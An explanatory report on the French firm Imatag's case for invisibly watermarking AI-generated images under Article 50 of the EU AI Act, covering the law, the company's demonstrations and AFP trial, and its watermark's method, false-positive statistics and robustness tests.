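# Imatag's advocacy of watermarking AI-generated content under the EU AI Act

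## Who is Imatag, and what does EU law require of AI-generated content?

Imatag is a French company that sells invisible watermarks for photographs and video. These are signals that software hides in an image's pixels, too faint for people to notice but readable by a matching detector. The company built its business on tracing copies of ordinary photographs, and now also argues that AI-generated pictures should carry such a mark. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has obliged companies that offer image, video, audio or text generators to ensure that machines can recognise the output as AI-generated. Whether this obligation requires the kind of mark Imatag sells is a separate question, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

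### The company

Imatag was founded in Rennes in May 2015 and has about 24 employees, according to *IMATAG*, an entry in the startup database Motherbase. The entry traces the company to "image experts and photo enthusiasts" who met at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. Co-founder Mathieu Desoubeaux is the chief executive. According to a profile by CEPIC, a trade association of picture agencies, he thinks people underestimate how much images are worth in licence fees and how much it harms a brand when a product photo leaks before launch.

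News and photo agencies are natural customers for Imatag. Desoubeaux's slides for a CEPIC event, Imatag's *SECURE AND MONITOR YOUR VISUAL CONTENT* (2018), describe how an agency loses track of a picture as people repeatedly share it after the agency delivers it to newspapers, websites and broadcasters. The company hides an identifier in the picture before delivery, searches the web for copies and reads the identifier in any it finds. Imatag announced in a press release that the international news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) had chosen the service to track its photographs. Customers can also use the tool to spot legitimate shares, as Toulas (2020) noted in *Invisible ‘Imatag’ Image Watermarks to Change the Tech Leak Landscape*.

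Brands buy the technique mainly to protect against leaks. Pictures of an unreleased product pass between employees, suppliers, partners and market research panels. According to the trade magazine GRC Outlook, they are often sent by plain email or shared drive, protected only by a confidentiality agreement. If each recipient's copy carries a different hidden identifier, the brand can tell whose copy appeared online. Film studios have long used this method, called forensic watermarking, against piracy. Desoubeaux told GRC Outlook that Imatag had made it available to any industry that depends on controlling its images.

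In both uses, the customer owns the picture and wants to know where it went. Under the AI Act, the question is whether AI generated the picture, and the person asking is usually a stranger with a copy. The same technique can work for this purpose, but people other than the owner must be able to run the detector, which wasn't necessary when an agency was tracking its own photographs.

### One picture, from generator to social media

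*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), a study of image generators under the AI Act, divides marks into visible and invisible ones and notes that developers can apply either kind during or after image generation. Whether a mark is information attached to the file or a signal inside the image itself also matters for Imatag's argument.

Microsoft Paint, the drawing program that comes with Windows, can put all of these on a single image. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, reverse-engineered the software to find out how. When a user asks Paint for an image, Paint sends the request to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns the moderated text and a GUID, a long number used as a unique identifier. On recent PCs with the necessary hardware, the image model then runs on the user's own machine, and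 Paint writes the number into the finished picture's pixels as an invisible watermark. Paint also has a setting for a visible watermark, but Li found that it has no effect on the invisible one.

Paint also adds signed metadata to the file. It follows C2PA, the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which users see as Content Credentials. *AI Watermarks*, a blog post by the consultancy DataNorth, says this record can show who signed it, whether anyone edited the picture, what other material went into the picture and which AI processes were used. The signature is a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the record or the picture. This makes a credential hard to forge, though deleting one takes no skill. Li reports that Paint saves AI-generated images only in formats that preserve the metadata.

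The user now posts the picture of the flooded street on a social media site. The site shrinks the picture, compresses it again and writes a new file, which may leave out the metadata. DataNorth lists social networks, content management systems and image optimisation services among the places where metadata can be lost, and taking a screenshot has the same effect. If so, visitors to the site receive a picture with no credential. They cannot conclude anything from its absence, since a genuine photograph posted there would have lost its credential too.

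The visible label is still on the image of the flooded street unless somebody has cropped it off. The invisible watermark is also there if its signal was strong enough to survive the compression, but a visitor would need the right detector to find it.

Metadata can carry a full history but is easily lost, while a watermark stays with the picture but carries very little information. Companies have started to use both. According to DataNorth, OpenAI puts C2PA metadata and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, on supported images. Desoubeaux described a version of this idea in the 2018 slides, where the hidden identifier leads back to the metadata that a file has lost. He also claimed in the slides that 97% of images on the web have no metadata, a figure that comes from a company selling a product to solve that problem.

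### The provider's duty to mark

The AI Act gives different duties to the company that offers an AI generator and the organisation that uses it. Under the legal definition that accompanies *Recital 133* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Microsoft is the provider of Paint's image generator. A newspaper that uses it to illustrate an article is a deployer, but someone who uses it to make a birthday card at home is neither.

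The social media site is also neither a provider nor a deployer if it only hosts the picture, so Article 50 does not require it to preserve the metadata that the provider attached. This matters for Imatag's case because a provider that wants its mark to survive has to choose one that can last without the site's help.

Under the amended Article 50(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In judging feasibility, providers may consider the limits of each type of content, the costs, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

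Article 50 does not define "effective", "interoperable", "robust" or "reliable". On a plain reading, an effective mark identifies content as AI-generated, an interoperable one can be read by other companies' tools, a robust one survives uploading, and a reliable one rarely causes detection errors. Signed metadata on an open standard does well on interoperability but badly on robustness, while a proprietary watermark tends to do the opposite. IPTC (2026), the press industry's standards body for photo metadata, concluded that no existing solution meets all four criteria, and noted that anyone checking a picture for watermarks currently has to try each system in turn. IPTC has a stake in metadata, but a study for the European Commission (2026) on marking images and video similarly found that several techniques show promise but none is a complete solution across all contexts.

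The wording about feasibility means that a provider does not have to do what nobody can yet do. It also ties the duty to the state of the art, so a mark that was good enough in 2026 may not be good enough a few years later.

The duty to mark output does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning, or systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The European Commission also treats source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters as outside the duty.

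The mark need not be visible. IP STARS, a guide to intellectual property firms, notes that Article 50(2) does not expressly require marking that people can perceive, a point the Commission stressed in its draft guidelines. Article 50(5) makes this slightly less clear, because it requires that people receive "the information referred to in paragraphs 1 to 4", which includes paragraph 2, in a clear and distinguishable manner. But paragraph 2 itself covers only machine-readable marking and detection. On that reading, an invisible watermark can count towards the duty, while it is doubtful that a visible logo alone would meet it.

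The law leaves the choice of technique open. Recital 133, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists watermarks, metadata identifications, cryptographic methods for proving provenance and authenticity, logging methods, fingerprints "or other techniques". It allows for combining techniques and for marking in the underlying model as well as in the finished product, so a small company that builds on somebody else's model would not have to develop its own mark. Logging and fingerprinting do not require adding anything to the image. With logging, the provider keeps a record of what its system produced. With fingerprinting, it stores a compact description of each output and later compares suspect images with it.

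In principle, a provider could therefore comply without a watermark if another combination of techniques met the four criteria. The voluntary Code of Practice and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give more detail, but only the Act is binding among the three texts that Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) compares. The Commission could narrow providers' choice of techniques, since Article 50(7) lets it impose common rules if it finds a code of practice inadequate.

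### The deployer's duty to disclose

Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people that an image, recording or video is artificial if it is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A newspaper that publishes the image of the flooded street as if it showed a real street in a real town must disclose that the image is artificial. If the newspaper published an obvious cartoon from the same generator, it would not have to disclose this under Article 50(4), but Microsoft would still have to mark the file.

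Deployers have a lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. They must disclose that such content is present, but in a way that does not spoil the work. Under Recital 134, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, disclosure should also not interfere with the work's normal exploitation and use.

The rule for text is narrower. Deployers must disclose AI-generated or manipulated text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for the publication. This exempts most newspapers that edit what they print. Both parts of Article 50(4) also exempt uses that the law authorises in criminal investigations.

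An invisible watermark does not fulfil this duty, because the disclosure must reach people clearly, no later than when they first encounter the content. At most, it can help a deployer, or someone checking on the deployer, find out that a picture was AI-generated.

### Dates and fines

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before Article 50 began to apply, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a paragraph to Article 111 that gave providers of systems marketed before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). According to the preamble, the four months give providers time to adapt without disrupting the market.

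According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the extension covered only the marking duty, not other transparency obligations such as deepfake disclosure. A newspaper therefore had to label its deepfakes from 2 August. Generators that came onto the market after that day had to mark their output from the start, and older generators have had to do so since the December deadline.

Under Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for the preceding year, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that fines are lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. The Digital Omnibus caps fines for "small mid-caps", the next size up, at whichever of the two amounts is lower, so a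 small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can be fined at most €3 million.

National authorities enforce most of these rules, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises many of the largest generators. The amending regulation generally gives it exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and of those inside very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can order a provider to change its practice, accept binding commitments in place of a finding of breach, and impose fines itself. These duties and penalties fall on providers and deployers. A company that only supplies the watermark, as Imatag does, is accountable to its customers, rather than to the regulator, for how well the watermark works.

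## What has Imatag said and done in public about marking AI-generated content?

Imatag first marked AI-generated images in public in November 2023. Since then it has argued mainly that invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata should be used together, and it has made this argument to photo agencies, publishers and standards bodies rather than to lawmakers.

### The SDXL Turbo demonstration

On 28 November 2023, Stability AI released SDXL Turbo, a model that turns a written prompt into an image in less than a second. Two days later, Imatag put a demonstration on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Visitors could type a prompt, receive an image with an invisible watermark, then compress or recolour it and see whether a detector still found the watermark. Imatag had altered the generator to add the watermark as it created each image.

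Imatag (2024) explained the method in a post on 22 January 2024 and called it "a step in the right direction" towards open watermarking for generative AI. Developers could add the mark to their own copy of the model with five lines of code. Imatag also published a detector for the mark and four versions of the altered component, from weak to extreme.

Imatag acknowledged that anyone could use the published tools to put the mark on a real photograph and pass it off as AI-generated, and wrote that it did not pretend the demonstration was secure. The post also advertised the company's paid product by telling readers who wanted better security to get in touch.

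The demonstration used a zero-bit watermark, which carries no message and can only be detected as present or absent. If someone had made the picture of the flooded street with the demonstration's generator, the detector could have shown that the picture came from that generator, but could not have led anyone to a record of who made it or when. Imatag gave watermarks that carry a message as one reason to contact the company.

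Imatag's Hugging Face page later showed runtime errors for the demonstration and for a second one that watermarked text, but developers could still download the image models.

### The argument for joining watermarks to C2PA

Imatag made its general case for watermarking in an undated blog post, *Integrating Watermarking into C2PA Standards*, subtitled "A Must for Online Content Authenticity". It starts from the claim that files lose their metadata when people share them, and Imatag has been gathering evidence for this for years. C2PA, whose standard depends on metadata, links to a 2019 Imatag study of news sites in its guidance for developers, where it warns that many publishers, including the New York Times, strip metadata from images. In July 2021 the French Ministry of Culture published another study of how press publishers use image metadata, which Desoubeaux presented that September,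 according to CEPIC's *Mathieu Desoubeaux* (2021).

Imatag also argues that a mark in the pixels survives where metadata does not. In the 2018 slides, it said its watermark resisted compression, cropping, flipping, colour changes and screen capture. This claim needs testing more than the rest of the argument, because whether a mark survives depends on the particular watermark and on what people do to the image.

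A surviving mark can then lead back to the lost metadata. Watermarks usually hold only 40 to 100 bits, according to the European Broadcasting Union, or EBU (2025), which examined C2PA for a research project on disinformation. Forty bits can store about five letters, far too little for an image's history but enough to give each of a trillion images its own number. So the watermark carries a reference number, and a database stores the full record under it. C2PA calls this a "soft binding". The ordinary "hard binding" is a cryptographic link that breaks if the file's bytes change, even if the picture looks the same.

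Imatag concludes that each technique needs the other. In the flooded street example, the social media site deletes the credential, a visitor's software reads the number in the pixels, and the database returns the credential with its signature intact. This works only if somebody keeps the database running and the visitor's software can identify the right detector.

OpenAI combines C2PA and SynthID for much the same reason, but it describes SynthID as an additional signal, not as a way to recover the credential. A watermark with no link to the metadata can be enough to show whether AI made a picture. The link matters to someone who also wants to know who made the picture, when, and what happened to it afterwards.

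### The trial with AFP

Imatag put its argument into practice in a trial with the news agency AFP and the camera maker Nikon. Nikon announced in January 2024 that it would test an image provenance function in AFP's workflow. The trial took place during that year's US elections, and AFP (2025) declared it a success the following February. AFP wanted to prove that its own news photographs were authentic, whereas Article 50(2) requires providers to mark artificial pictures.

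Suppose an AFP photographer takes a picture of a campaign rally with a prototype Nikon camera. The camera signs the file with C2PA credentials at capture, and AFP stores this original on a secure server. An editor then works on a copy without the credentials. Before AFP sends the edited copy to its clients, Imatag's software hides an identifier in it that points to the stored original. Imatag keeps a copy of the edited picture and the information needed to decode the identifier.

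A fact-checker who later finds the rally picture on social media can upload it to a verification plugin that AFP helped to develop. The plugin uses Imatag's system to find the mark and read its identifier, then fetches the matching original from AFP. The fact-checker then has to compare the two pictures by eye, because a watermark can survive an edit. If somebody had added a thousand people to the crowd, the mark might still lead back to AFP, and the fact-checker would need the original to see that they had been added.

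The system can confirm that a picture came from AFP, but it cannot identify a fake. When the plugin finds no mark, the EBU points out, either something destroyed the mark or Imatag never marked the picture. An AI-generated picture of a rally would normally give this result, but so would a genuine photograph from another agency.

AFP said the trial had shown that it is possible to guarantee a news photograph's authenticity "throughout the entire distribution chain", and it described the watermark as tamper-proof. Its announcement gives no figures for how many photographs it marked or how often the plugin recovered the identifier. The EBU, which took its diagram of the workflow from Desoubeaux, was more cautious and set out what the system depends on:

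- AFP's database and the watermark detection servers have to stay available.
- Nobody must be able to extract the signing key from the camera, or feed it a false image between the lens and the signing system.
- The watermark has to survive editing and conversion to other formats.
- Nobody must be able to copy the watermark onto another picture or create a valid one on demand.

If the last condition fails and someone copies a mark onto a fake, the mark would lead viewers to a visibly different photograph, so comparing the two by eye gives some protection. It would not help people who only checked whether a mark was present.

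The same arrangement could work for AI-generated images. A generator would sign each picture as artificial, store the record and hide its reference number in the pixels. Neither of Imatag's two public projects did this. The marks in the AI-generated SDXL Turbo images didn't link to any record, and the AFP marks linked to records of real photographs.

### Imatag's statements since the trial

On 26 February 2025, less than two weeks after AFP's announcement, C2PA added Imatag's image watermark to its list of watermarking algorithms. A credential can name the algorithm behind its soft binding so that software can look for the right kind of mark. The entry gives the algorithm's name, the type of media it works on and a contact address, but no test results.

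That May, Imatag sponsored a panel at the annual congress of CEPIC, the picture agencies' association. Desoubeaux moderated it with Paul Melcher, who handles Imatag's strategic partnerships. CEPIC (2025) advertised the session with the line "Think metadata can protect your images? Think again."

Imatag was more favorable to metadata in October 2025, when it welcomed a report on C2PA by the World Privacy Forum, a research group that had cited the company. Imatag (2025) urged platforms, developers, standards bodies and creators to adopt C2PA responsibly. It supported making provenance metadata more durable through watermarking and other means, and giving creators control over details such as their location and identity.

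These two aims conflict somewhat. A mark that survives every copy can still identify a photographer who would rather stay anonymous, and the EBU warned that careless use of watermarks with C2PA can breach people's privacy. Imatag's answer was to let creators use pseudonyms and to disclose as little as possible. Desoubeaux said that being cited "confirms that our approach can make a meaningful difference", though a citation is limited evidence for that.

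The company's 2026 announcements are mostly about copyright. *Photo agencies can now pursue infringements on non-exclusive content* (2026) describes a partnership with the image-tracking firm Pixray. In it, Desoubeaux listed the existing uses of Imatag's watermark as certifying authenticity, protecting against leaks and monitoring use. He did not mention labelling AI-generated images.

On 21 July 2026, twelve days before Article 50 began to apply, Imatag (2026) announced a partnership with ImageRights, a firm that pursues unlicensed uses of photographs. In the announcement, Imatag described itself as "an active contributor" to provenance standards, including C2PA. Its entry in C2PA's list is concrete evidence of involvement, but the description is not specific about what Imatag contributed. In describing itself this way, Imatag did not claim to be a "Contributor Member", a formal C2PA membership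 class that the security company Verimatrix announced it had joined.

### Imatag and the AI Act

Imatag did not mention the AI Act, Article 50 or the Code of Practice in its January 2024 post, its October 2025 statement or its July 2026 announcement. The closest thing to a position on the law is an article Melcher published under his own name, *Since every company in the world communicates with visuals* (2026), on the trade site Kaptur about two months before Article 50 began to apply. He told publishers that "a digital watermark alone does not cover the obligation", and that compliance rests on signed metadata and robust invisible watermarks, with fingerprinting or logging as a fallback.

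This is close to Imatag's view, but the article does not mention Imatag, and its author note describes Melcher as the head of a consultancy. Melcher also wrote that deployers must preserve the marks that providers attach, but Article 50(4) requires deployers only to disclose deepfakes and certain texts.

According to *What the EU's New AI Labelling Law Means for Photographers* (Cohen, 2026), Melcher also warned that once AI labels become normal, people may take a missing label as proof that a picture is real. This bears on Imatag's business because, if he is right, marking artificial images creates a reason to mark authentic ones too, as AFP did.

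IMT Starter's *Tag. Detect. Control* names Vivien Chappelier, the engineer behind the SDXL Turbo demonstration, as chief technology officer of Label4.ai, another French watermarking firm. In a joint press release with the research institute b<>com (2026), Label4.ai described its watermark as "directly compliant with the requirements of the AI Act", though the duty falls on the company that offers the generator, not on the watermark. According to its chief executive's profile on the World Policy Conference website, the firm is actively engaged with the European Commission on Article 50(2).

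Watermarking companies had several chances to influence or join the Code. The public consultation drew 187 written submissions, according to the European Commission's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025). Developers of marking and detection tools also attended the first workshops, according to the Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025). Imatag did not say in any of the statements above whether it took part.

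Companies that sell marking tools may sign the part of the Code for providers, and Label4.ai has done so. Imatag was not among the 266 signatories that the European Commission (2026) listed on 18 November 2026. Signing is voluntary, so Imatag's absence does not show that it opposes the Code.

Imatag would gain from a legal duty to watermark. Its customers today are mostly agencies and brands that choose to track their pictures, and such a duty would add companies that offer image generators in the EU and have no watermark of their own. Some sales material already links Imatag to compliance. Its listing on the marketplace of the software company Orange Logic advertises "compliance, integrity, and trust" but doesn't specify which rules it covers. Fotoware, which sells software for managing image collections, presents Imatag as a supplier of certificates and watermarks in its article *The EU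 AI Act and DAM*. This marketing is not evidence that Imatag has lobbied for such a duty.

### How Digimarc and CEPIC see the question

Digimarc, an American competitor, makes nearly the same argument as Imatag but presents it as a reading of the law. Digimarc says that attaching C2PA metadata to a file may not be enough to meet the Act's robustness and reliability criteria, because the information has to survive common events such as posting on social media. A watermark can persist and reconnect the picture with its metadata.

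Digimarc has also been more open about its part in setting the rules. It says it contributed to the Code, and it co-chairs the C2PA task force on watermarking. Version 2.1 of the C2PA standard made watermarks a recognised way to recover credentials, as Digimarc (2024) announced when it launched a product that does this. Digimarc has the same commercial interest as Imatag, so the fact that they agree adds little independent support. Like Imatag, it was not on the November list of signatories.

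In *The transparency obligations of the AI Act take effect*, CEPIC tells its members that the Act is technology neutral and recommends that they keep using IPTC metadata fields to identify AI-generated content. Agencies already fill in these standard fields to describe photographs. One field records the type of source and has a set value for pictures made entirely by a trained AI model.

CEPIC's *Thank You to IMATAG* (2025) shows that Imatag is a CEPIC member and has sponsored its congress, so CEPIC has no obvious reason to be hostile to Imatag. But CEPIC's members have a different problem from the one Imatag describes. An agency that delivers a file directly to a magazine can state in the metadata that AI made the picture, at almost no cost. The difficulty begins when the magazine publishes the picture and strangers copy it. CEPIC encourages its members' customers to preserve the metadata,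 but this helps only as far as those customers and the sites that copy from them cooperate.

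## How does Imatag's watermark work, and how robust is it?

In a January 2024 post, Imatag explained in detail how the watermark in the SDXL Turbo demonstration works. The watermark combines Stable Signature, a method of building a mark into an image generator, with Imatag's own detector, BZH. Imatag sells a different watermark, lamark, which it included in its tests without explaining how it works.

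### Building the mark into the generator

Researchers at Meta and Inria developed Stable Signature for latent diffusion models. These models first produce a compressed numerical version of a picture, which a component called the decoder then turns into pixels. Stable Signature changes only the decoder (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, *The Stable Signature*).

The researchers start by training two neural networks together. One hides a random string of bits in ordinary images, and the other, the extractor, reads the bits back. Before the extractor reads the images, the training software crops, compresses or otherwise alters them, so that the extractor learns to read damaged copies. The researchers then discard the first network and keep the extractor.

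Next they choose one fixed string of bits and adjust the generator's decoder until the extractor can read that string in the decoder's pictures. A second training goal keeps each picture close to what the original decoder would have made. This stage needs fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor.

From then on, the generator watermarks its images without extra computation, and someone who runs it on their own computer has no separate watermarking step to switch off. This helps less if the unmarked decoder is already public, which Imatag noted was the case for Stable Diffusion.

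Stable Signature detected 99% of unaltered pictures with a 48-bit string and a false-positive rate of one in a billion. It detected 84% when only a tenth of each picture remained, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. Fernandez and colleagues measured the detection rates on 1,000 images per key, but calculated the false-positive rate from a formula because it was too small to measure.

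The watermark held up worst against resizing and strong JPEG compression. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot et al., 2025) explains that compression weakens the mark because the decoder adds fine detail, so the mark ends up mostly in the detail that JPEG discards first. Vivien Chappelier, who built Imatag's demonstration, co-authored the paper.

### What Imatag changed

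Imatag replaced the extractor with BZH ("Blind Zero-bit Hiding"). BZH turns the picture into a vector of *d* numbers and measures how closely it matches a secret vector generated from a key, rather than reading a string of bits. Imatag trained it to be robust to cropping, resizing, JPEG compression and recapture, such as photographing a screen.

Imatag also relaxed the requirement that a marked picture resemble the one the original decoder would have made. The picture only had to be plausible, since Imatag reasoned that a company would not normally release the unmarked version for comparison. Training balanced plausibility against a strong match with the secret vector, and Imatag varied the weight given to the match to produce the four strengths of its demonstration mark.

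Before detecting the mark, the software shrinks every picture to 256 pixels along one side. This helps the mark survive downscaling, but Imatag has to retrain the decoder for each output size and each new key.

### How often would the detector flag an unmarked picture?

Each vector can be pictured as an arrow in *d*-dimensional space. The detector computes the correlation *c* between the two arrows, both scaled to length 1. The value of *c* is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A marked picture should give a high *c*. An unmarked picture should give an arrow in a random direction, which in a space of many dimensions is nearly always almost at right angles to the secret arrow, so *c* is close to 0.

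The detector then works out how likely an unmarked picture would be to reach a correlation above *c* by chance. The arrows that do so all end on a cap of the sphere centred on the secret arrow, so the probability is the cap's share of the sphere's surface. Imatag gave this formula:

$$P(C>c) = I_{1-c^2}\left(\frac{d-1}{2}, \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here *I* is the regularized incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistics with values between 0 and 1.

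The formula actually gives the two-sided probability, which is twice what Imatag describes. Because *c* appears only as a square, the formula also counts the cap on the opposite side of the sphere, where the correlation is strongly negative. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, use an equivalent formula for a detector that ignores the sign of the correlation. For a positive *c*, the one-sided probability is half as large:

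$$P(C>c) = \frac{1}{2}\, I_{1-c^2}\left(\frac{d-1}{2}, \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is easy to check in three dimensions. With *d* = 3, Imatag's formula reduces to 1 − *c*, but such a cap covers only half that share of a globe's surface, (1 − *c*)/2. At *c* = 0 the cap is a hemisphere, so the answer must be one half, but Imatag's formula gives 1. The error is harmless in practice because it overstates the risk of a false positive.

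In three dimensions, only a nearly perfect match would be convincing. With more dimensions, a moderate match is much stronger evidence. With 256 dimensions, a correlation of about 0.19 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising by luck, and a correlation of about 0.42 has a one-in-a-trillion chance.

The formula holds if the arrows from unmarked pictures point in every direction equally often, or if Imatag draws a new random key for every test. The demonstration used one fixed key, so only the first condition could apply. If the arrows from unmarked pictures clustered near that key, the detector would flag far more of those pictures than the formula predicts.

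Imatag found that the raw output was uneven and corrected it with whitening, a mathematical transformation that centres the output and removes the correlations between its numbers. It derived the transformation from Flickr100k, a collection of ordinary photographs, and checked it on 5,000 AI-generated images without the watermark. If the formula holds, the probabilities it gives for such images should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A statistical test strongly rejected an even spread before whitening (p = 4 × 10⁻³⁴) but found no significant departure from one afterwards (p = 0.26).

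That check covers most of the distribution, but not its extreme end. Among 5,000 unmarked images, only about five should fall below a threshold of 10⁻³, and none is likely to come near 10⁻¹², so any claim about errors that rare depends on the formula.

The threshold matters a great deal at the scale of the web. If a platform checked a billion unmarked images, a threshold of 10⁻³, which Imatag says the research literature generally uses, would produce about a million false positives. A threshold of 10⁻¹² would produce, on average, one false positive per trillion unmarked images. However, a stricter threshold also misses more marked images, particularly after editing.

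### Imatag's 2024 test

Imatag tested its marks on about 5,000 images that it generated with SDXL Turbo, using captions from a public photo collection as prompts. It compared four kinds of mark:

- the demonstration mark, which the generator adds as it creates the picture
- BZH marks at three strengths, which Imatag's software adds to the finished picture
- lamark, which also goes on the finished picture
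- DCTDWT, an older open-source watermark that Stable Diffusion's code used by default

For most of the marks, Imatag measured the change to the picture using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the pixels before and after marking. PSNR is expressed in decibels, and a higher figure means a smaller change. The three BZH marks averaged 46.8, 43.8 and 41.9 dB. Imatag called the first almost invisible and the last slightly visible. Lamark averaged 45.0 dB and DCTDWT 42.6 dB. At 45 dB, a typical pixel value changes by about 1.4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

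| Editing | Changes | Lamark | Other marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Detected perfectly | DCTDWT and the weak demonstration mark did worst |
| Moderate | Brightness × 1.5, 50% central crop, JPEG quality 80 | Ahead of all the others by a large margin | DCTDWT did worse than random guessing; the demonstration marks stayed competitive |
| Heavy | Brightness × 1.5, half size, 50% crop, JPEG quality 50 | Level with the middle BZH mark | Only the strongest BZH mark still did reasonably well |

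Imatag concluded that lamark was still the best choice for anyone who wanted both security and a good compromise between visibility and robustness. The moderate test supports the claim about visibility and robustness. The heavy test supports it less clearly because lamark lost its lead there, although it alters the image less than the BZH mark that matched it. Only the most visible of the three BZH marks held up reasonably well after heavy editing.

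The results are nearly three years old and come from Imatag, which sells the winning product. Imatag published them as graphs without a table of detection rates. The only outside competitor it tested was DCTDWT, which it considered too weak to survive even unintentional changes. A comparison with other commercial watermarks would better show whether lamark is a good choice.

It is also hard to tell from these results whether the watermark in the picture of the flooded street would survive. The social media site shrinks and recompresses the picture, as in the heavy test, but does not brighten it or crop out half of it. The mark might therefore do better than in the heavy test, but Imatag did not publish a result for shrinking and recompression alone, which is the more common case.

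In *Watermarked (extreme) VAE for SDXL*, the page for the strongest version of the demonstration mark, Imatag says the mark survives "most editorial changes". According to the January 2024 post, however, some simple geometric changes could defeat the demonstration. The post also describes the strongest version as "very visible", which would rule it out for most users.

### Robustness is not security

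Pictures get brightened and compressed in ordinary use. Testing whether a watermark survives such changes measures its robustness, which *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) defines as survival against a class of changes specified in advance. Security concerns attacks by people who study the system to defeat it, and a watermark can be robust but have poor security.

Imatag acknowledged this difference and wrote that the fixed key alone made the demonstration insecure. A secure system would need several keys and change them often, ideally after every use.

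But the detector would then have to try every key the company had ever used. This takes longer, and each key adds another chance of a false positive. With 1,000 keys, a threshold of 10⁻¹² per key gives an overall rate of about 10⁻⁹, or one false positive in a billion images instead of one in a trillion. For this reason, Imatag considered using a new key for every picture unworkable. It also considered this approach less robust.

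Someone with enough skill can remove or forge many current watermarks, and free access to a detector makes this easier because its results reveal something about the hidden signal. Imatag concluded that companies should always control and limit access to detectors, even those that return only a yes or no.

Imatag partly followed its own advice. It kept the full BZH detector private and let people query it through an online service. It published a simpler network, trained to recognise only the demonstration mark so that releasing it would not weaken marks made with other keys. The published detector estimates its false-positive rate by comparing a picture's score with those of a million ordinary photographs, so it cannot establish a rate much below one in a million, which is far above the 10⁻¹² that Imatag used as its strict threshold.

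Later research supports Imatag's caution. Gesny and Giboulot, of Inria in Rennes, compared two modern neural watermarks, Video Seal and TrustMark, with Broken Arrows, a classical method from 2008. They used 200 photographs, set all three marks to 42 dB and allowed one false positive in a million. The neural marks were not significantly more robust than Broken Arrows and were considerably less secure. Gesny and Giboulot warn that publishing the detector of such a system fully compromises it.

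They did not test BZH, and they left out cropping and other geometric changes, which modern methods usually handle. But BZH belongs to the same family, since Imatag derived it from HiDDeN, the neural design behind many of these systems. Gesny and Giboulot, however, favour zero-bit watermarks for tracing content, and cite a 2018 patent document by Chappelier, Desoubeaux and a colleague as an example. The two researchers have also published with Chappelier, so they have a connection to the people behind Imatag's technique.

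If detectors are restricted, the visitor who finds the flooded street on social media may not have access to the right one. Researchers have looked for a watermark that anyone could check but only the key holder could create, much like a digital signature. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), earlier work showed that a robust version is possible in principle but intractable in practice with current techniques. For now, a company has to choose how much security to give up for openness, and the Code of Practice also has rules on that choice.

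### What independent experts have found

The most relevant outside assessment is computer scientist Mario Fritz's study of images and video, which the European Commission published in May 2026. Fritz finished the manuscript in October 2025 and gives his own views, not the Commission's. The Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026) presents it, along with studies on text and audio, as technical evidence for the Code of Practice.

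In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, Fritz (2026) judges current watermarks "moderately robust". They survive simple changes and make it harder to pass off AI content as human work, but extreme changes can break them. He finds no method clearly better than the others, and expects a continuing arms race because formal guarantees seem unlikely. Most of the research is academic, and there is little experience with watermarks that companies have deployed widely.

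There is less evidence on video watermarks. Researchers developed most of them to protect copyright and have not tested whether they suit AI-generated content. Evaluations usually use short clips, and heavy compression combined with geometric changes still breaks many systems. Imatag also sells video watermarks, but its 2024 test covered only still images.

Like Imatag, Fritz nonetheless recommends that providers attach signed metadata and, wherever feasible, add an invisible watermark. He has no watermark to sell, so his agreement supports the general argument better than Digimarc's does. He differs from Imatag on openness. He prefers systems that remain secure even when attackers know the method, and warns that keeping detectors from the public reduces outside scrutiny.

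Fritz also suggests tests for a watermark, including JPEG compression at quality 75 and 50, blurring, resizing and cropping, with a count of missed marks and false positives after each change. Imatag's two tests covered most of these changes, but only in combination, so they do not show which one did the damage. As a rough guide, Fritz considers image quality acceptable above 30 dB. All the marks for which Imatag gave a figure were well above this, but Imatag described the one at 41.9 dB as slightly visible, so a mark could meet Fritz's guideline and still be noticeable.

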